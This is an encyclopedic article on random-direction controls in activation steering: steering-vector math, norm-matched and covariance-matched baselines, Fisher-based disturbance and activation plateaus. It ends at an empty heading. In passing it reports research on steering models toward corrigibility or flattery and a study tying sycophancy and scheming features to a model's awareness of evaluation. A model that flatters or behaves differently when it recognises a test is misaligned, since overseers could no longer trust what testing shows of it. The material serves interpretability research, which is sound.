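# Random-Direction Controls in Activation Steering

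## Steering vectors and the question a random control answers

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations as it runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. The vector usually represents a concept or a behavior, such as refusal, flattery or talk of weddings. If adding a flattery vector makes the model flatter more often, a random-direction control helps check whether the concept of flattery caused the change. The experimenter repeats the run with a vector of the same size in a random direction and compares the results.

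### How steering works

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the residual stream has 1,600 dimensions.

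A steering vector is a vector that the experimenter adds to the residual stream during inference, that is, while the model is processing or producing text. If $h$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer and $v$ is the steering vector, the later layers receive

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

where the coefficient $c$ sets the strength, and a negative $c$ pushes the opposite way. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made such vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. With the resulting vector in place, the model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

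One pair of prompts is a noisy basis for a vector. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over a whole dataset of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. For a dataset $D$ of questions $p$ with positive answers $c_+$ and negative answers $c_-$, the vector at layer $L$ is the mean difference

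$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_+)-a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

where $a_L$ is the activation at the answer letter. Whatever the two members of a pair share cancels in the subtraction, and the averaging reduces the quirks of single questions. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes by the developers) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at a coefficient of +1, and lowered it to 0.45 at −1. Larger coefficients degraded the quality of free-form text, so they kept to a limited range.

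Four quantities describe how hard a vector pushes and what it does to the output.

- The norm of a vector is its length. Its relative strength is that norm divided by the typical norm of the residual stream at the same layer. This ratio can be large: Turner and colleagues found that their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, at a coefficient of 10, had nearly ten times the norm of the stream it joined. By their rough estimate, the vector then determined about 90% of what the later layers received.
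- Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual token, so lower is better. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector cut perplexity on sentences about weddings to 0.875 of its unsteered value and left it almost unchanged, at 0.994, on other sentences.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For next-token probabilities $P$ without steering and $Q$ with it, the divergence is $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, which is zero when steering changes nothing.
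- Off-target KL is the average of that divergence over prompts that have nothing to do with the concept. It captures disturbance where the vector has no business causing any.

### The attribution problem

When a model flatters more after an experimenter adds a flattery vector, there are at least two possible explanations. The vector may represent the concept of flattery, so that the later layers compute as they would in a context that calls for it. The effect may instead come from the vector's size. A large vector in any direction gives the later layers activations unlike those in training, and the answers may drift toward agreement, or toward an even split between the options, for reasons unrelated to flattery.

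The vector may also carry an artifact of its construction. The two prompts in a CAA pair differ in their final letter as well as in behavior, and Panickssery and colleagues observed that activations always separate by letter. If the flattering answer was labeled "A" more often than "B" in the construction data, the mean difference would include a push toward "A", which would look like flattery on a test with the same imbalance. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), who present the *SteerCheck* audit method for steering experiments, add that a vector meant to reduce flattery may instead give the model a general tendency to oppose the user.

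A comparison with the unsteered model cannot separate these explanations, because the unsteered model has no added vector. The random control adds a vector generated without the concept or the data used to construct the concept vector. The experimenter draws each coordinate independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, then rescales the result to the norm of the concept vector. The vector is called isotropic because every direction is equally likely, and the control is called norm-matched because the two vectors have the same length. Later sections cover comparison vectors that keep more of the concept vector's properties.

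Such a vector carries almost none of the concept, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size in $d$ dimensions, or 0.025 in GPT-2-XL. Luo and colleagues drew 320 random vectors for the larger model Qwen3-14B and found that their cosines with a CAA vector had a standard deviation of 0.014. An effect is generic if vectors of comparable strength produce it regardless of the concept they represent, and concept-specific if it depends on the direction of the concept vector and suitable comparison vectors do not reproduce it.

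### An invented example

In a made-up example, a researcher builds a flattery vector, asks a model 100 questions and counts the flattering answers. The model gives 20 flattering answers without steering, 45 with the flattery vector, and an average of 38 with random vectors of the same norm.

The concept vector adds 25 points over the unsteered model and random vectors add 18, so 7 points are attributable to the concept vector's direction. Without the random control, a researcher would have attributed all 25 points to the concept.

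If the random vectors had averaged 21 instead, they would account for one point out of 25. General disturbance would then be a poor explanation of the result, and the researcher could fairly say that this direction does something most directions of the same length do not.

Now suppose the random vectors still average 38, but their scores range from 20 to 60. A random vector could easily score 45, so the 7-point gap is weak evidence. The same gap would be good evidence if every random vector had scored between 36 and 40. A researcher who tested only one random vector might have drawn the 20 or the 60 and reached opposite conclusions. The researcher therefore needs to test many random vectors and look at the spread of their scores, called the null distribution, as well as the average. If 30 out of 100 random vectors score 45 or more, the usual estimate of the probability of scoring that high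 by chance is $(30+1)/(100+1)$, or about 0.31.

Even with a narrow spread, the 7 points only approximate what the concept contributed. The subtraction assumes that the concept vector disturbs the model as much as a random vector of equal norm does, and that the effects of the disturbance and the concept add up. But Turner and colleagues found that their anger vector changed next-token probabilities less than a random vector did. A random vector can also move the score in the opposite direction from the concept vector. In a steering experiment from *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured rate by 6.58 percentage points, so a gain of about 17 points over the unsteered model was a gain of about 24 over the control.

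### Three claims

"Steering worked" can mean that steering changed the behavior, that the vector's direction mattered, or that the direction represents the concept it is named after. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

To show that steering changed the behavior, the researcher only needs to compare the steered and unsteered models on enough test questions. Results from random vectors would not change the fact that the score rose from 20 to 45 in the invented example.

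A random control tests whether the direction of the concept vector mattered. If the concept vector moves the score well beyond the null distribution, the size of the push cannot be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues call this comparison the standard evidence for attributing an effect to a concept, but they object that it covers less than researchers often assume. Random draws sample only directions nearly perpendicular to the concept vector, so the test compares that vector only with directions almost unrelated to it.

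The claim that the direction represents the named concept is much stronger. A random control can undercut it, since a researcher has little reason to think a vector represents flattery if random vectors produce as much flattery. But the control cannot confirm the claim, because a vector that encodes an artifact can also have a much larger effect than random vectors.

Gao, Peng and colleagues documented such a case in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026). They used NormBank, a dataset that marks behavior in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected, and built CAA vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed but reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector for "expected" should then have favored A, but across four models the vectors kept favoring the old letters. The average shift toward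 the original target letter was 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while the shift toward the intended meaning was −0.33. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the average effect of random vectors of equal norm from both figures, so the direction mattered, but in this test it was tied to an answer letter. The artifact is not universal, since on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments about actions, the vectors followed meaning more than letters.

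Steering vectors for unrelated purposes can reveal the same gap. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that the steering vector for a task had a normalized effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, against 0.175 for a random direction of the same norm. This would count as a success if the random direction were the only control, but a steering vector for a different task scored 0.665 at that norm. The model responded far more to some directions than to others, but the experiment gave no reason to think that the intended task distinguished the effective ones.

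### Where the control came from

Random controls predate activation steering. They came from work on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe with high accuracy may have found the property in the activations, or it may have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On part-of-speech tagging, a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%,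 a selectivity of 26 points. Control tasks are still standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), a forerunner of work on steering vectors, describes a method for measuring how sensitive a network's classifications are to a concept vector. The researcher trains this vector by contrasting examples of the concept with random examples. To guard against meaningless vectors, the researcher repeats the training, typically 500 times, and keeps the concept only if its scores differ reliably from the chance value of 0.5.

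In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the same reasoning to interventions. They erased a linguistic property from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, by removing the directions from which probes could read it, and measured how well the model still predicted words. Because any damage to the activations might hurt prediction, they also removed an equal number of random directions. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random removal lowered it only to 89.7%. Erasing grammatical dependency labels lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but this involved removing 738 directions. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop was not specific to those labels.

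A tie with the random control can also mislead. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most cases, erasing the directions for the correct answer barely reduced accuracy. Removing a few random directions had no effect either. Rozanova and colleagues argue that the erasure probably removed too little from a very large space, so the tie doesn't show that the models made no use of the answer.

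Random vectors appeared in steering research in 2023, at first as one comparison among several. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) steered LLaMA-7B toward truthful answers by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads (components within a layer). The combined score for truth and informativeness was 30.5 without steering, 31.2 with random directions and 42.3 with a mean-difference direction. But the random directions barely disturbed the model. Their KL divergence from the unsteered output was 0.02, compared with 0.27 for the mean difference, so they were a weak test of what a disturbance of equal size would do.

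Turner and colleagues used random vectors that year to find out how much internal noise GPT-2-XL tolerates. They gave each vector the same norm as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at every token position. At a coefficient of 1, the completions changed little. At the norm corresponding to a coefficient of 10, they changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent. Turner and colleagues concluded that the model is somewhat resistant to random perturbation and that consistent feature directions are what control it.

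Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, reported something similar for vectors trained to cause the largest possible change in a model's later layers. Random vectors of the same length mostly yielded rephrasings of the unsteered answer, if they changed it at all. Their explanation was that a random vector is unlikely to overlap much with any of a model's important directions, even if there are a great many of them. They offered the observation about random vectors as a subjective impression from their experiments. Reading completions this way will catch a model that produces gibberish, but it could easily miss a rise in flattery from 20 answers in 100 to 38.

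## How a vector of a given size disturbs a model whatever its direction

Adding a random vector to a model's activations can change how often the model flatters, even though the vector has no connection with flattery. Part of this effect follows from geometry and is about the same for all vectors of the same length. The rest depends on how sensitive the model is to changes along the vector's direction. This sensitivity can differ many times over between vectors of equal length. Both parts matter because a norm-matched control relies on the assumption that it disturbs the model about as much as the concept vector does.

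### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Let $u$ be a fixed vector of length 1, such as a flattery direction, and $x$ a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine is the dot product $u\cdot x$. All directions of $x$ are equally likely, so rotating the axes until $u$ lies along the first one changes nothing, and the cosine becomes the first coordinate of $x$. That coordinate is as often negative as positive, so its mean is zero. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same mean, which must be $1/d$. Hence

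$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]=0,\qquad \mathrm{sd}(\cos)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

For Qwen3-14B, with $d = 5{,}120$, this gives the 0.014 that Luo and colleagues measured. About 90% of their random vectors had cosines between −0.022 and 0.024 with the concept vector. The probability of a cosine of at least $t$ is no more than $e^{-dt^2/2}$, which is about $10^{-100}$ for $t = 0.3$. An experimenter could not realistically draw enough isotropic vectors to find one that even moderately resembles the concept vector.

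By the same symmetry, an average fraction $k/d$ of a random vector's squared length lies in any fixed $k$-dimensional subspace. If a model reacted strongly to only ten directions out of 5,120, about 0.2% of a random vector's squared length would lie along them. A random vector is also nearly perpendicular to the activation $h$ it is added to, because $h$ does not depend on the draw.

### What normalization does to the original signal

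A transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 apply RMSNorm before each block. RMSNorm rescales the activation to a fixed length, $\sqrt d$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The block's input therefore depends on the activation's direction but not its length.

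Let $\eta$ be the relative strength of an added vector $v$ that is perpendicular to $h$. By Pythagoras, the sum has length $\|h\|\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. If $\hat h$ and $\hat v$ are $h$ and $v$ rescaled to length $\sqrt d$, the rescaled sum is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}\,\hat h+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}\,\hat v$$

The first factor is what remains of the original signal.

| Relative strength $\eta$ | Original signal | Added vector | Rotation of the activation |
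|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 11° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 63° |

At $\eta = 0.2$, the block still receives nearly all of the original signal. At $\eta = 2$, it receives less than half, and everything the model had computed at that position shrinks by the same factor, including information unrelated to the steering target. At $\eta = 10$, a tenth of the signal would remain, which is consistent with Turner and colleagues' rough estimate for their anger vector.

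A concept vector perpendicular to the activation causes exactly the same loss, because the calculation uses only lengths and angles. But concept vectors need not be perpendicular to the activation. If the cosine between them is $\rho$, the cosine between the activation before and after steering is

$$\frac{1+\eta\rho}{\sqrt{1+2\eta\rho+\eta^2}}$$

At $\eta = 1$, this gives 0.81 for $\rho = 0.3$ and 0.59 for $\rho = -0.3$, against 0.71 for a perpendicular vector. Equal norms therefore guarantee equal rotation only if the vectors also make the same angle with the activation.

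Some steering methods restore the activation's original length after the addition. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares CAA with a variant that does this. Restoring the length changes the size of the steered activation relative to whatever later layers add to the residual stream. It does not bring back the lost signal, since the next block would have rescaled the activation anyway.

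Those later layers can also undo part of the disturbance. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an injected vector through later layers. The cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed residual streams rose back toward 1, and the component along the injected vector decayed roughly exponentially. The residual stream tends to grow in norm from layer to layer, which could raise the cosine by diluting the vector. But dilution would not shrink the component along the vector, so later layers must have written in the opposite direction.

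Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that if the experimenter adds a vector at every token position and keeps increasing the coefficient, normalization eventually makes the model's output depend only on the vector and its sign, and not on the prompt. This holds for random vectors as well as concept vectors, although different tokens come to dominate the output. With a coefficient of 200 on a "joy" vector, the dominant tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

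### Average shift and spread

Dilution does not tell us which way a behavior score will move. For small vectors, a Taylor expansion does. Let $s(h)$ be the score, for instance the probability of a flattering answer. Then

$$s(h+v)-s(h)\approx g^\top v+\tfrac12\,v^\top K v$$

where the gradient $g$ contains the slope of the score in each direction and the matrix $K$ of second derivatives describes its curvature, that is, how the slope changes along the way.

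Now let $v$ be an isotropic random vector of length $r$. The first term averages to zero, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely. The second term does not cancel, since reversing $v$ leaves it unchanged. Each squared coordinate of $v$ averages $r^2/d$, which gives

$$\text{mean shift}\approx\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K)}{d},\qquad \text{spread}\approx\frac{r\,\|g\|}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(K)/d$ is the average curvature over all directions, and the spread is the standard deviation due to the first-order term. The mean of a null distribution therefore depends on curvature, while its width depends on how sensitive the score is to small changes. Doubling the vectors' length quadruples the mean shift but doubles the spread. A vector pointing straight along the gradient would move the score by $r\|g\|$, about 72 times the spread when $d$ is 5,120.

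Converting log-odds into probabilities is one common source of curvature. Suppose a model gives a flattering answer with probability 0.20, and random vectors add normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the log-odds. The average probability rises to about 0.24. If the initial probability is 0.80, the average falls to about 0.76. The noise moves both probabilities toward 0.5 on average, even though the average log-odds do not change. This effect alone may explain a rise in flattery under random steering.

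Testing both $v$ and $-v$ separates the two terms:

$$\frac{s(h+v)-s(h-v)}{2}\approx g^\top v,\qquad \frac{s(h+v)+s(h-v)}{2}-s(h)\approx\tfrac12\,v^\top K v$$

Replacing $v$ with $-v$ reverses one part of the effect and leaves the rest unchanged. A researcher who tests only $v$ cannot tell the unchanged part from steering.

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce flattery, and its negation, on Qwen3-14B. The vector raised their score by 4.23 and its negation lowered it by 3.90. Nearly all of the effect, about 4.07, therefore reversed with the sign, and about 0.17 stayed the same. This split is approximate because they set the strengths by off-target KL rather than by vector length. On Gemma-3-27B, with a new set of factual claims, both the vector and its negation lowered the score, although the vector should have raised it. One would expect this if the disturbance from adding any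 vector of that size outweighed the effect of its direction.

In the Qwen3-14B experiment, isotropic random vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, although their mean cosine with the concept vector was almost zero. Subtracting that average from 4.23 would leave 3.11 for the concept vector's direction, well below the 4.07 from the comparison of signs. The gap may arise because the average curvature over all directions differs from the curvature along the concept vector, or because the random vectors needed a greater length to reach the same KL, beyond the range of a second-order expansion. Either way, the mean of the random controls is an uncertain estimate of how much the concept vector's own disturbance contributed.

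### Equal norms, unequal disruption

The same kind of expansion shows how far a vector shifts the model's predictions. For a small coefficient $c$, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering is

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the predictions react to a small change in each direction. There is no first-order term because KL is zero without steering and can never be negative.

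*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for steering at the very end of the network, $v^\top F v$ is the variance of the changes in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, with each token weighted by its current probability. A vector that raises all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, while one that raises one likely token's logit relative to another's can change them a lot. For earlier layers, *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives $F=J^\top H J$, where $H$ is the Fisher matrix at the output and $J$ describes how the final activation responds to a small change at the steering layer.

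A made-up model illustrates the effect. It has a two-dimensional activation and three possible next tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One unit along the first axis raises the logit of A by 1, and one unit along the second raises the logit of C by 1. Under these probabilities, the variance of the logit change is $0.50\times0.50=0.25$ for the first axis and $0.01\times0.99=0.0099$ for the second.

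| Added vector | Approximate KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1, first axis | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| Length 1, second axis | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Length 5, first axis | 3.13 | 1.81 |
| Length 5, second axis | 0.12 | 0.86 |

When both vectors have length 1, the first disturbs the predictions 17 times as much as the second. At length 5 the ratio falls to about two, and the approximation overestimates the KL for the first vector and puts the second at a seventh of its true value. Someone who used the approximation to match the second vector's disturbance to that of the first at length 1 would choose a length of 5 and cause seven times the intended disturbance.

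Real models are far more uneven than this. Wang and colleagues calculated $F$ exactly in GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) for 100 contexts at each of four layers. They summarized it by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sensitivity. The median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, but they could examine only the 50 most sensitive directions in those models, so the true figure may be higher. If six equally sensitive directions accounted for all the sensitivity, a vector in their span would cause nearly 700 times as much KL as a typical random vector of the same length.

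The true ratio depends on where the concept vector lies. Random directions disturbed LLaMA-7B far less than the truthfulness direction did, but they disturbed GPT-2-XL more than the anger vector did.

The formula is inaccurate about the size of large disturbances, but it can still rank directions. Wang and colleagues used $F$ to find the vector that produces a given change in verb form, such as "run" to "runs", with the least effect on other tokens. When they replaced $F$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally sensitive, off-target KL rose by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small. At the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median factors were 1.79 and 2.45, but the difference was not significant at the deepest layers tested in these two models.

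This unevenness also affects comparisons of behavior scores. Solving the KL formula for $c$ and inserting the result into the first-order change in the score gives an expression that Luo and colleagues use to argue for matching by KL:

$$\Delta s\approx\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{g^\top v}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the off-target KL. If two vectors have the same $\kappa$, they differ only in how well they line up with the score's gradient relative to the disturbance they cause. If they have only the same norm, one may score higher simply because it disturbs the predictions more.

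Both $g$ and $F$ change from prompt to prompt, so the same vector may be mild on one prompt and disruptive on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of such differences in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. For each prompt, they split a steering vector into a part that points toward a fluent output with the concept and a part perpendicular to that direction. They argue that a researcher can estimate the size of the perpendicular part but cannot predict whether it will help or hinder the concept.

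### Plateaus, thresholds and saturation

The quadratic formula also implies that disturbance grows smoothly from the start, which seems to hold for averages over many texts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) rises with the square of the coefficient near zero. The proof covers vectors built as a difference of means, but the reasoning applies more generally, because shifting perfect predictions can only make them worse. In eleven real language models, they found that cross-entropy followed the predicted U-shape around zero and leveled off at large coefficients, where the output no longer depends on the prompt.

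Real activations seem to sit on a plateau where small changes have little effect on the output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the activation of the last token after the first layer of GPT-2 Small and rotated it toward random points, keeping its length constant. The KL divergence from the original output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a random point instead, the divergence rose immediately. Adding a perpendicular vector rotates an activation by 40° if the vector is 0.84 times as long as the activation.

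The edge of the plateau depends on the direction. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations, which had a typical norm of 56, in small steps and recorded where the output changed fastest. This happened after an average distance of about 21 when they moved toward other real activations, and about 26 when they moved toward random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Isotropic directions have even less effect, so Heimersheim and Mendel considered them a poor baseline. They later became less confident in the difference between real and covariance-matched directions, after follow-up work suggested that the choice of baseline might explain much of it.

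Averaging over many tokens would blur such thresholds if they lie at different strengths, which may be why the cross-entropy curves look smooth.

Plateaus also occur in models other than GPT-2. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations gradually from one prompt's value to another's in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed near its starting point, then jumped and settled near the other prompt's output. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models had none. Among the other model families they tried, Gemma was an exception.

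Normalization probably doesn't cause the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found almost the same curves in a version of GPT-2 Large without its normalization layers. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement, so a vector added early passes through more layers that can suppress it.

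*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the most detailed test on newer models, covering six with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must store them in overlapping directions, which creates noise. Theory predicts that the network will suppress this noise while still responding to the concepts themselves. If so, a push along one concept direction should leave the plateau at a shorter length than a push split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described the response by an exponent $p$, where $p = 2$ corresponds to a quadratic formula like the Fisher approximation and a higher value means that a split push must be longer to have the same effect.

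In Gemma-2-9B, the exponent averaged 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts, as in CAA, and 2.03 for isotropic random directions. For contrast directions, it was above 2 in all six models. The departure from 2 makes little practical difference, since at $p = 2.42$ an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 6% further than either alone. Single directions differ much more from one another, and the most responsive had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive, measured by KL. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect a general robustness to unfamiliar activations instead of noise suppression, but the differences in sensitivity would remain either way.

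These thresholds can make a norm-matched control misleading. In Gemma-2-9B, two contrast directions, for wealth and gender, had a larger median effect than random directions at every angle tested. At some strengths, then, a concept vector may have left the plateau while a random vector of the same norm has not. The random vector will do almost nothing, and the concept vector will look specific even if any vector past its own threshold would have changed the behavior in the same way. Researchers can check this directly by increasing the strength of the random vectors until they also disturb the output.

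## Types of control vector, matching of strength, and number of draws

If a norm-matched random vector barely disturbs a model, an experimenter can draw the control from a different set of directions or raise its strength. Both choices affect which explanations the comparison can rule out. The result also depends on how the experimenter picked the layer and coefficient, and on how many control vectors they tested.

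### Choosing the direction

An experimenter can rescale any control vector to the norm of the concept vector. The table lists what each type keeps besides the norm.

| Control | Construction | Also keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random normal coordinates | Nothing | Any vector of this length has the effect |
| Covariance-matched | Difference between two random points with the covariance of real activations | The typical variation in each direction | The vector lies where activations vary most |
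| Principal-component | Random mixture of the main components | The subspace of greatest variation | Any vector in that subspace has the effect |
| Sign-randomized | Mean difference after random swaps within pairs | The prompts and the method | Any vector from these prompts has the effect |
| Unrelated concept | The same method applied to another concept | A consistent contrast between examples | Any concept vector has the effect |
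| Random autoencoder feature | One feature direction, picked at random | Membership in a learned set of directions | Any feature has the effect |

The principal components of a set of activations are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Luo and colleagues took the first eight in Qwen3-14B and mixed them with random weights:

$$v_{\text{PCA}}=\frac{U_8\,a}{\|U_8\,a\|},\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(0,I_8)$$

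where the columns of $U_8$ are the components. Vectors in such a small subspace often resemble one another. If a fraction $q$ of the concept vector's squared length lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, its cosine with random vectors from that subspace has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q/k}$. Luo and colleagues measured 0.338, which implies that about 91% of their CAA vector's squared length lay in the eight dimensions. At equal off-target KL, the top 5% of these controls raised the behavior score by more than 3.84, against 2.35 for the top 5% of isotropic vectors. The principal-component control was therefore much harder to beat, partly because some of its vectors resembled the concept vector.

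For a sign-randomized control, the experimenter takes the activation difference $d_i$ for each of the $n$ construction pairs and gives it a random sign $\epsilon_i=\pm1$:

$$v_{\text{shuf}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,d_i$$

A sign-randomized vector can still align closely with the concept vector or its negation. The control also can't distinguish the concept from artifacts in the data, because a swap reverses every difference between the two answers. In Luo and colleagues' construction data, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes", so a vector that merely pushed the model toward "No" could also outperform the sign-randomized vectors.

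Steering with a vector for an unrelated concept tests whether a vector built from any consistent contrast would have had the same effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built CAA vectors for seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then measured how each vector affected the other six behaviors at a relative strength of 0.20. The average absolute change in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths. Pairs of vectors with higher cosine similarity tended to raise each other's behavior more, with a rank correlation of 0.29. A researcher should therefore check that the "unrelated" vector is close to perpendicular to the concept vector.

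Confirming that the unrelated vector steers its own concept also helps, since a vector that has no effect on any concept is a poor control. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) includes this check for the vectors for two behaviors in fine-tuned models. In Qwen3.5-9B without that fine-tuning, a vector for one behavior left the other behavior at 0% at every layer and coefficient tested.

When the second vector does have an effect, the reason may be unclear. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised a measure of evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming did. Both concepts may be relevant to whether a model recognizes a test, or many other features might also raise the measure at the same strength. Steering with features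 unrelated to either concept would help decide between these explanations.

Such features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large pool of directions, using only a few of them for each token. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the reconstruction of an activation $x$ as

$$\hat x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,w_i$$

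where $b$ is a constant vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is. For any one token, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers usually label a feature after the texts that activate it most. They steer with it by adding $w_i$ to the residual stream or by fixing $f_i$ at a chosen value. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains why they use $w_i$ for this purpose and not the weights that detect the feature: the detection weights may reflect more than the feature itself.

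As a control, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added a randomly chosen feature at the same coefficient as the features they studied. For methods that switch features off, *REINS* (2026) uses a control that sets an equal number of random features to zero. This matches the number of features but not the size of the change. Most features are already at zero for any given token, so switching off a random selection may change almost nothing, and beating such a control is weak evidence.

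### How a GPT-2 study changed the baseline

The choice of control has overturned conclusions before. In 2024, several researchers studied which directions GPT-2 is most sensitive to, usually with an isotropic random vector as the baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an isotropic vector points mostly in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model reacts to it weakly. By comparison, the model will seem unusually sensitive to almost any direction taken from real activations.

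Heimersheim and Mendel had tried to correct for this with covariance-matched random points. But moving an activation $x$ toward such a point $x'$ means adding a multiple of $x'-x$, and the $-x$ term removes part of the original activation. SAE features and steering vectors don't necessarily do this, so the baseline was now too strong for a fair comparison.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced the earlier baseline with two "mixture" baselines. One is the difference between two random points drawn with the covariance of real activations, and the other is the difference between two real activations from other texts. Neither uses the activation under test. They perturbed GPT-2 Small's layer 6 activations along each direction, over about 2 million tokens, and measured the KL divergence between the original and perturbed next-token predictions.

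On average, directions that contained $-x$ changed the predictions more than the mixtures did, and isotropic vectors changed them least. The two mixtures had nearly the same effect, so the subtracted activation probably explains much of the gap Heimersheim and Mendel found between real and random targets.

The new baselines also changed two conclusions about SAEs. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction disturbed predictions far more than an isotropic step of the same length, so the errors seemed pathological. The errors at layer 6 looked ordinary when compared with the mixtures, although the match varied across layers. Feature directions also seemed less important, because all of them had more effect than isotropic vectors but only some had more effect than the covariance-matched mixture. The strongest directions came from SAEs that use fewer features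 per token.

These results are averages for one small model, and Lee and Heimersheim found the pattern less clear in individual curves. Still, a CAA vector is an average of differences between real activations, so a difference between two unrelated activations is a natural control for it.

### Matching the strength

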